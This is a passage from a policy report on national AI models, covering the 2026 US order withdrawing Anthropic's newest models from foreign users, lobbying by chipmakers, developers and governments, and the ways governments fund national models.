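The damage was probably modest for most customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. If Opus 4.8 gave a firm nine-tenths of the benefit it would have had from Fable 5, then going without Fable 5 for 19 days, about a twentieth of a year, meant the firm lost about half a per cent of a year's benefit. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software lost more, because they had no close substitute. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter, reported by DW, that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools.

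Many European companies still prefer American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes researchers who say that most firms choose on performance and price, and that sovereignty matters mainly in regulated sectors such as finance and energy or where trade secrets are at stake. This is expert opinion, not a count of contracts signed after the order. Two of the article's examples, Google's cloud deals with the French company Thales and the Spanish company Telefónica, date from May, too early to show how firms reacted to the order.

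Some companies protect themselves by using several suppliers. Siemens and Renault both use American, European and Chinese models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the order did lasting damage because customers, especially in Europe, learned that they need a fallback. He also reports that American companies are increasingly interested in open models. But the most capable open models were Chinese, which worries some Western firms, and Washington might later forbid American companies to use them.

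### What the case proves about national models

The June order shows that the American government can withdraw a frontier model worldwide overnight, with a private letter and against the developer's wishes. Contracts and friendly relations did not protect anyone. For a government whose armed forces or hospitals would rely on a foreign model, this may be reason enough to keep an alternative.

The episode is much weaker evidence that another cutoff is likely. It was a single order that lasted 18 days, from an administration already in conflict with the company. The government also had to cut off Americans to enforce the order, which made it hard to sustain. That obstacle may not last, because a developer that learns to verify nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the episode as a step towards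 making cutoffs normal.

Staged releases look more likely than another sudden shutdown. The late-June preview gave a chosen group the newest models first, but it needed no export-control order, disrupted no existing service and attracted far less protest. If this becomes standard practice, foreign users will mostly face delays of weeks or months. A national model would help only if it lagged the newest models by less than the length of the delay.

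The case also does not show that a national model would have filled the gap in June. Mistral, France's leading developer, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's (Semafor). Valuation is a crude measure of ability, but it indicates how much less Mistral could spend. Even GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese open model that can spot many of the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, showed no sign of being able to combine them into working attacks by itself, according to Kahn. A weaker national model would not have replaced Mythos 5 for a bank that lost access to it, and a firm that lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 instead.

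A national model would be far more useful if every American service stopped at once. The June order did not test this, because it left all the older American models running.

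## Who lobbies whom for national AI?

Lobbying over national AI takes five forms. Companies that sell chips and models urge governments to build their own AI. Would-be national champions ask their own governments for contracts and lighter rules. Governments lobby abroad for their champions, and they also ask Washington for chips and access to models. American developers tell Washington that they need its help to stay ahead of China.

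### Suppliers urge governments to build

In February 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "every country needs sovereign AI". According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, he also told the UAE's AI minister that building a model around a nation's language and culture was not very costly or hard. That is true of a modest model like Taiwan's TAIDE, but not of a frontier model. Huang has since made the same case in Japan, France, Britain and several other countries. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI belongs in every country's infrastructure alongside roads and electricity.

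*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) studied this campaign through posts on Nvidia's corporate blog. It found that Nvidia was working on AI infrastructure with more than ten countries, including India, Denmark, Thailand and Japan. Nvidia lobbied Japan's government to generate more electricity for data centres. In India it has trained over 100,000 developers. This helps India, but developers who learn on Nvidia's tools will probably find it harder to switch to another company's chips.

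Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that financial year, roughly a tenth of its revenue. These sales do not show that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, changed any government's mind. In June 2025 he appeared in London with Prime Minister Keir Starmer and said that Britain lacked its own AI infrastructure. Starmer promised £1 billion at the same event towards a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity, but his government had already accepted that target in January, when it adopted Matt Clifford's action plan.

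OpenAI began a similar effort, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, offering to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, it wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. It announced sites in Norway and the UAE that year. In the Norwegian announcement, which Yew and colleagues quote, OpenAI appealed to "sovereign AI" and promised local start-ups and researchers priority access to the computers. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models it sells this way, so a customer reaches at most the second degree of sovereignty, a foreign model hosted at home.

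### Is sovereign AI mainly a way to sell chips?

ICTworks calls sovereign AI a "sales channel" for Nvidia's chips, paid for by the public. Yew and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument, comparing AI suppliers with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century.

Those companies worked under concessions, which gave them exclusive rights to the oil in a territory. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to present it as Saudi Arabia's partner in modernisation. The story helped the king extend his authority and the company keep his support. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which turned an argument about who should control the oil into one about how to calculate Iran's share. Oil states won better contracts in the 1970s,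 but many still could not see what the companies were doing, so their new authority was partly nominal.

Yew and colleagues see a similar exchange in AI. The vendor offers partnership and national leadership, and ministers get a visible achievement. The vendor then supplies the chips, models and training, so the country may have little say over how its land and electricity are used. Vendors sell encryption and local data storage as sovereignty, although an American cloud company can still cut customers off and may have to hand their data to American authorities. Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" to governments and "self-sovereign AI" to companies, the latter partly as a way to cope with government scrutiny.

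Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to obtain a resource that the host country had, whereas AI companies bring one that they say any country can develop. Another difference makes the buyer's position look worse. Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980, and it kept the wells. A government that took over a data centre would own chips that go out of date within a few years, and it would have to buy replacements from Nvidia or one of its few rivals.

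Governments can still have valid reasons for wanting national AI when the companies promoting it stand to profit. South Korea's effort gained support after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which Seoul regards as Korean, as disputed with Japan. Nvidia was not responsible for that grievance or for Washington's decision to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026.

Huang's financial interest is a better reason to doubt his advice about how much to buy. Nvidia earns far more from a national data centre than from a small team that retrains a downloaded model, though the small team may be all that a language programme needs. In a paper described by Computer Weekly, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain estimated that the United States and China attract about 65 per cent of investment in the AI value chain, and advised other countries instead to spend selectively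 at home and work with trusted partners.

### Would-be champions lobby their own governments

Mistral had influence with the French government almost from the start. In September 2023, five months after Mistral was founded, the government appointed the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee advising on generative AI. Another member, Cédric O, was a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In March 2024, the committee recommended that France invest €5 billion a year in AI for five years. Although the committee also included economists and researchers with no stake in Mistral, Mensch and O were advising the government on a policy from which their company could profit.

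Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, wanted the Canadian government as a customer as well as a funder. The government had already promised money for Cohere's computing. In August 2025 the two signed a memorandum to explore where federal departments could use the company's technology. A memorandum is weaker than a purchase contract, but a young company can show it to foreign buyers as a reference.

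Germany's Aleph Alpha shows how little political support can help a company's product. The company had good access to ministers in Berlin and lobbied them for lighter AI rules. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not a sufficient business by itself, and the company shifted towards helping customers deploy AI, including other developers' models.

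### France, Germany and Italy defend their developers

Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced European law most in late 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Mensch argued that the law should regulate applications, such as a tool for screening job candidates, rather than the models underneath them.

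In November the French, German and Italian governments adopted much the same position, and the talks nearly collapsed. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish basic information about their models but would face no penalties at first. The three governments said untested rules would hold back European developers trying to catch up with American ones.

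They lost on the principle. Under the deal of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

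France, Germany and Italy got more of what they wanted in the details. The threshold was about 250 times the compute used to train the first SEA-LION, and probably more than any European company had used to train a model by then. Open-weight models could be exempt from some of the paperwork, and developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied. Days after the deal, Macron still complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced, but all three governments approved the law in February 2024.

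Later that month, Mistral released its strongest model without publishing the weights, and Microsoft announced that it would distribute the model and take a small stake in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because France had argued for independence from American technology. The deal shows that a rule written to protect a European champion can also benefit its American partner, though it does not prove that Microsoft was behind the lobbying.

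Governments also help domestic AI companies get into high-level meetings. According to The National, the chief executives of France's Mistral and Britain's Synthesia and a founder of India's Sarvam AI were on the guest list for the G7 summit in June 2026. Macron also invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which put Mistral alongside far larger frontier developers.

### Governments ask Washington for chips and models

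The Gulf states needed American permission to buy advanced chips in large numbers. In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of its AI company G42, went to Washington to lobby for it. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy American officials.

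During Trump's visit to the Gulf that May, the two countries announced a giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's approval covered about a third of the chips it had hoped to receive in one year.

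European leaders asked for access to American models. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries before the June order. At the G7's opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick a plan to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

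The Europeans appealed to American self-interest. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen pointed out that the two sides already depend on each other's technology and have connected financial systems. Macron repeated his commercial warning to Washington and said he expected progress within weeks, Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's* reports.

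The trusted-partner programme that Washington created was for companies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Members were promised access to models before their public release, and companies were keen to join, although The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the programme.

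Even Britain, one of America's closest partners, temporarily had less access to American models. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By 12 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

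In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The accord does not grant a right to use American models, and the G7 countries do not appear to have won one. The Gulf states had more to trade because they could offer money, cheap energy and a break with Chinese suppliers, while the Europeans mostly offered to remain customers.

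### American developers point to China

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. It asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, a trade that Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also notes. It wanted Washington to promote American AI abroad and to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works. OpenAI wrote that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

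OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The Action Plan of July 2025 backed exports of complete American AI systems to allies, but did not settle the copyright question. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them himself, so Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* overstates the order by describing it as a moratorium.

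The industry used the same argument in elections. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman is a donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns). The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a bill to make developers publish safety plans. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the group's claim that such laws would "open the door for China to win". New York's governor still signed an amended version of the bill in December 2025.

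A weakness of the China argument is that companies can use it to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports because Chinese developers would use the chips to catch up. Nvidia wants looser controls because it thinks a ban gives Huawei the Chinese market and helps Huawei improve. In December 2025 Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, out of its annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) calls this a victory for Nvidia, but the White House had also opposed the measure, so the effect of Nvidia's lobbying is hard to judge. Days later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers.

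By 2026 the companies' agendas had widened. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that they were lobbying for supportive industrial policy as much as against regulation. From July to September OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, while Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls, child safety and the cost of electricity for data centres, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 lunch that governments should not "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

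### What the registers record

American law requires companies to report their spending on lobbying federal officials every quarter. The table's 2025 figures come from Issue One, except those for Anthropic, which come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Infobae, except those for Meta, which come from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

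| Company | All of 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia spent only $640,000 on lobbying in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI spent $3.53 million and $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and by the end of September both had passed their 2025 totals. Six companies, including these three, Alphabet and Microsoft, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. Most of them were representing other clients' concerns, and few can have been pressing for national models.

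The totals depend on the counting method. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying. Outside firms such as BGR Government Affairs also file their own reports for Nvidia, which may explain some of the gap.

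Lobbying filings list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed the bills. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter and listed three bills on chip exports. One was the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips through the cloud. Four of the five lobbyists named in the filing had worked in Congress or the executive branch, which is better evidence that Nvidia had access to officials than that its lobbying succeeded.

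These reports also exclude election money. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is several times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The donors did not all support the same policy, since Anthropic's share includes money for a group that favours stronger safety rules.

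Lobbying registers elsewhere are hard to compare with the American one. Canada's register lists arranged conversations with senior officials but not what lobbyists spend, and the EU's gives spending only in broad bands. Neither would include Mensch's seat on a French advisory committee. The American register does not cover Huang's speeches to ministers in Dubai or Nvidia's requests to the Japanese government.

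Pressure between states leaves even less of a record. The American law on foreign agents covers consultants hired by foreign governments but exempts accredited diplomats. Macron's appeals to Trump and the Gulf rulers' promises of investment are diplomacy, so outsiders learn of them from official statements and leaks. Politico revealed the White House's request about Britain's testers, which no lobbying register would have recorded.

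## How do governments pay for national models?

Governments pay for national models in six ways. They run contests, buy shares in developers, subsidise computing time, buy products, own developers outright, and support companies already at or near the frontier. In most of these programmes, a private company holds the weights, even when the public has paid for much of the training.

The sums that ministers announce are a poor guide to what governments have paid. An announced sum is a promise, and it may depend on a budget that parliament has not yet passed. A government commits money when it signs a contract, and spends it when the money reaches the developer or supplier. Several of the largest programmes have barely progressed past the announcement.

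### Elimination contests

South Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. That August it chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, and promised them processors, data and help with hiring worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry compares the teams' models at each stage and drops the weakest.

In the January 2026 evaluation, benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. The ministry dropped NC AI for its low score and Naver for using components from Alibaba. Both declined to compete for a second chance, so the ministry added a start-up, Motif Technologies, in February. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage were the three teams left after the next evaluation, in August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks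 amid confusion over sovereign model*. The third stage runs until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in mid-February and support them until the end of 2027, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

The project aims to build a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, so the target rises as better models come out. If the best foreign model scores 80 on a test, the team needs 76, but if a new model scores 90 before the next evaluation, the team needs 85.5. The percentage also understates the gap between models when scores are high. If the best model answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly, a model that answers 92 correctly meets the target, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

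The fiercest arguments were over the rule that teams must train their models from scratch. Naver had trained its own language model but used the part of Alibaba's Qwen that converts images into numbers. The head of another Korean start-up then accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by Zhipu, because certain settings in the two models were almost identical. Upstage showed its training records at a public meeting in January 2026, and the accuser apologised.

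The comparison was misleading because these settings, which adjust the strength of signals inside the network, usually start at 1 and often stay close to it. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) score about 0.99 out of 1, although the first setting is the largest in one list and the second is the largest in the other. Two unrelated models can therefore look like copies. Training records are better evidence, but a ministry has to ask for them before the contest starts.

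The government's main power over the companies is to take back the processors it owns, because the companies own their models and have already published the weights. The second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the application rules already allowed the government to adjust or suspend support if its budget required it, according to *Korea JoongAng Daily*. This flexibility makes it hard for a team to plan a long training run.

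A contest shows a government which developers are good, but the government splits scarce chips among them while the contest runs. Each finalist was to get 1,000 processors throughout 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the competing companies, when asked, told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take a different approach. Ryu also admitted that the contest had stigmatized the companies it eliminated.

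By October 2026 the ministry had decided to run a second, much larger programme alongside the contest. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that the contest is still needed, since companies and public bodies would probably choose a frontier model if Korea had one. The ministry responds that the contest's models will serve particular industries and the public sector, which is a reasonable use but less ambitious than the contest's original aim.

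### Buying shares in a developer

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA*, 2026) in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. The stake is probably the largest the Canadian government has ever agreed to buy in a technology company, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*.

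Canada's money is part of a funding round in which Cohere (2026) hopes to raise up to C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. If Canada invests its full amount at that price, it will own about 4.5 per cent of the company. Canada's national champion will be partly foreign-owned. The lead investor is Schwarz Group, a German retailer, and the other investors include Nvidia and a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco. Cohere is also merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha.

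In return, Cohere made five commitments, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). It committed to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, put at least C$1.7 billion into computing infrastructure there, stay incorporated and headquartered in the country, invest in research partnerships, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, to which "jobs and revenue targets are key", according to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, quoted in BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

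The government has not published the deal's commercial terms. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon said they were commercially sensitive and revealing them would weaken Canada's position in other negotiations. He also said the deal would keep Cohere's intellectual property in Canada and give the government "a seat at the table". The published commitments do not mention intellectual property, and Solomon did not say whether he meant a board seat. Canadians cannot tell whether their government could recover its money if Cohere missed its targets, or whether it would have any say over the model weights.

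A 4.5 per cent shareholder could not normally stop a sale, and Canada can already block foreign takeovers on national security grounds, so the shares add less to its legal control than they seem to. Their clearer advantage over a grant is that the government can sell them and recover some of its money, even if they have lost value.

Some industry experts object to the secrecy and to the government picking winners, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*. The objection to secrecy is easier to defend, because a government could publish the conditions without revealing the price it would pay for the next company. But any government that wants a national developer has to choose one somehow.

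Britain spreads smaller sums among younger companies. The £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, invests £1 million to £10 million at a time on market terms. It also offers each start-up fast visas and up to a million processor-hours on public supercomputers, enough to run about 114 processors for a year. By July it had backed four companies. Callosum works on computing infrastructure, Ineffable Intelligence on systems that learn without imitating human data, Isomorphic Labs on drug discovery and CuspAI on new materials. The fund may help Britain own part of the next generation of AI companies, but it is not a programme for a national model, since none of the four is building a general-purpose assistant to replace ChatGPT.

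South Korea's new frontier project is the largest of the three. The government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity and requires private investors to match it. Nam reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and the rest would buy training data. That is about $290,000 per processor, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and other costs. The 4.7 trillion won is half of what the ministry wants for AI in 2027, 9.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026).

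In October the new programme was still a budget proposal, and the money was to come from a Future Response Fund that needed its own law. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that the ministry planned to open a tender once parliament approved the budget in December, choose a lead developer as early as February and start in March 2027. An expert judge in the older contest complained to 이 that applications for the new programme would open before the contest had produced its finalists. Ryu called it unrealistic to match the richest American companies and hoped instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

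The ministry has not decided who would own the resulting weights. One option is a company set up only for this project, in which the state and several developers would hold shares. That company could own the model, and the government could negotiate a veto over the model's sale or release. If the state instead buys shares in an existing developer, it will probably be in much the same position as Canada.

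### Subsidised computing time

Computing is the largest cost of training a big model, so many governments pay for that and leave the rest to developers. The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years, a little under half of it for computing. India mostly pays for time on processors owned by private cloud companies. Approved users rent these processors at a subsidised rate that averages ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. By the end of 2025 the scheme covered more than 38,000 processors.

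Under the scheme, Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 processors for six months and nearly ₹1 billion in subsidies. In February 2026 it unveiled the resulting models, which have 30 billion and 105 billion weights, and published the weights soon afterwards. But India has spent more slowly than it planned. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the mission in the 2025–26 financial year and later cut the estimate to ₹8 billion. A processor on the government's list costs almost nothing until a developer uses it, so the number of listed processors is a poor measure of the programme's progress.

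One of the European Union's two schemes funds AI factories, which are public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. TechTarget's *The €200B gamble* gives a target of 15 by 2026, and the EU had selected 19 by October 2025. Several of these centres started with existing supercomputers, such as Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, so the number selected is not a count of new machines. The biggest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, but the EU had ordered it before the AI factories programme began.

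The planned gigafactories would be far bigger. The EU wants up to five, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, and has announced €20 billion for them. In January 2026 the member states changed the law so that the EU could pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Participating countries would have to pay at least as much, and private investors would cover most of the rest. No gigafactory was operating at that point. The often-quoted €200 billion for European AI includes €150 billion pledged by companies, which is not public money.

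Britain has offered time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, to companies that want to build their own models. One of them, the start-up Cosine, plans to use it to train a model called Lumen Sovereign. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large organisations have signed memoranda to help design the model, but not contracts to buy it (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). In June 2026 the government also pledged £400 million for computing. Later that year it published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer and domestic chips (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). The £400 million and the £1.1 billion may include some of the same money.

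Canada had used this instrument for Cohere before it bought shares. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to C$240 million towards a C$725 million computing project. Cohere turned to a data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American company, for the project. The government went further in its 2026 budget, promising Canadian companies 500 megawatts of computing capacity. It would either guarantee the financing of new data centres or buy capacity and resell it so that smaller firms don't have to outbid the giant cloud companies. Solomon said the government had not chosen the exact method.

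The developer keeps the weights in nearly all schemes that subsidise computing time. The state can decide who is eligible, ask for reports and refuse more time, but it cannot recall a finished model. Subsidising a start-up's computing is cheaper than owning a developer, and may produce useful research even if the company fails. But ministries like to divide the time among many users, which weakens these schemes. Giving 40 processors to each of a hundred projects takes nearly as many as Sarvam used, but none of the projects can train a large language model in a reasonable time.

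### The government as a customer

A government can also help a developer by buying from it. Britain's £180 million procurement programme pays small AI companies to solve problems that public bodies have set. The government announced the first two contracts on 2 December 2026 (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The companies keep the intellectual property they create and must do all the development in the UK.

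The two contracts pay for software and access to existing models, not for training a national model. Arondite, a defence company, will receive £3.1 million to build software that lets the armed forces switch between suppliers' AI models without changing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of running them.

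For their size, these contracts may do more for Britain's independence than a weak national model would. If a supplier cut off access, software that can switch suppliers would limit the damage, and open-weight models running on British machines would keep working.

Procurement also lets the state write requirements into the contract and refuse to pay if the product falls short. But contracts of this size cannot finance a large training run, and a start-up that tailors its product to one ministry may find no other buyers. A government that lets the supplier keep everything it builds can also become locked in to a domestic company, which is less dangerous than depending on a foreign one but can be just as expensive.

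### State-owned developers and sovereign wealth

The Gulf monarchies are the main examples of states that own their model developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which built the UAE's Falcon models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. The institute owns and publishes the models' weights, and in 2024 it promised $300 million for a foundation to support open models. Saudi Arabia's Humain, launched in May 2025, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centres and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model that the country's data and AI authority started.

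State ownership gives a government more legal control than any other funding instrument. The government can choose the model's languages, stop its release or replace its managers without negotiating with outside shareholders or a contractor. It can also keep paying for years without a profit. Private investors and customers would normally tell a developer that its product was not good enough, but the managers of a state company mainly have to satisfy the ruler who appointed them. Outsiders also struggle to learn what the programme costs, because sovereign wealth funds rarely publish accounts for individual projects.

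Much Gulf money goes to foreign developers instead of national models. In February 2026 Humain announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. These stakes may earn a good return and win goodwill, but they don't give the investors any right to the models' weights. If the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving foreigners, a Gulf shareholder would have no more right to the service than any other foreign customer.

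### Support for developers near the frontier

The United States has little need to create a national developer, so it mostly acts as a customer. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The companies keep their model weights, and the dispute with Anthropic showed how hard it is to change the terms of use after signing.

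The Genesis Mission is closer to a public programme for building models. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. An executive order cannot provide new money by itself. In December the department announced $320 million in funding. It also announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The laboratories will train some models themselves, which could give the government its own model weights. Where partners are involved, ownership will depend on each agreement.

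China's national and local governments more often invest. In March 2025 Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, raised at least 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, 500 million in Zhuhai and 300 million in Chengdu, about $250 million in all. Zhipu also had private investors, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In early 2025 China also set up a national AI investment fund with a registered capital of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Registered capital is the amount a fund's owners have committed to pay in over time, so it does not show how much the fund has invested.

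Zhipu owns its weights, as American developers do. Local Chinese funds often ask a company to open offices or bring business to their city, which can lead several cities to pay for similar facilities. State money probably matters more to Zhipu than Pentagon contracts do to OpenAI, because the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. Because a government has less influence over a developer that can easily raise money elsewhere, it has the least over the companies whose models it most wants.

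### How much of the money has governments' signatures on it?

The table separates what governments or their companies have announced from what they are known to have committed or spent.

| Programme | Instrument | Date announced | Sum announced | Committed or spent, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, foundation-model contest | Contest | August 2025 | About 530 billion won | Total spending not known |
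| Canada, Cohere shares | Equity | October 2026 | Up to C$1.6 billion | Payment in stages; amount spent not known |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Equity | April 2026 | £500 million | Four companies backed by July 2026; total not known |
| South Korea, frontier project | Equity | September 2026 | 4.7 trillion won | None as of October 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised compute | March 2024 | ₹103.7 billion over five years | Spent: nearly ₹1 billion in subsidies for Sarvam alone |
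| EU gigafactories | Subsidised compute | February 2025 | €20 billion | Not known |
| Canada, Cohere computing | Subsidised compute | December 2024 | Up to C$240 million | Committed: up to C$240 million |
| UK procurement programme | Procurement | September 2026 | £180 million | Committed: £5.1 million |
| UAE, Falcon Foundation | State-owned developer | February 2024 | $300 million | Not known |
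| Saudi Arabia, Humain's xAI stake | Sovereign wealth | February 2026 | $3 billion | Spent, according to Humain: $3 billion |
| United States, four Pentagon agreements | Frontier support | June–July 2025 | Up to $800 million | Committed to OpenAI at signing: just under $2 million |
| United States, Genesis Mission | Frontier support | December 2025 | $320 million | Amount spent not known |
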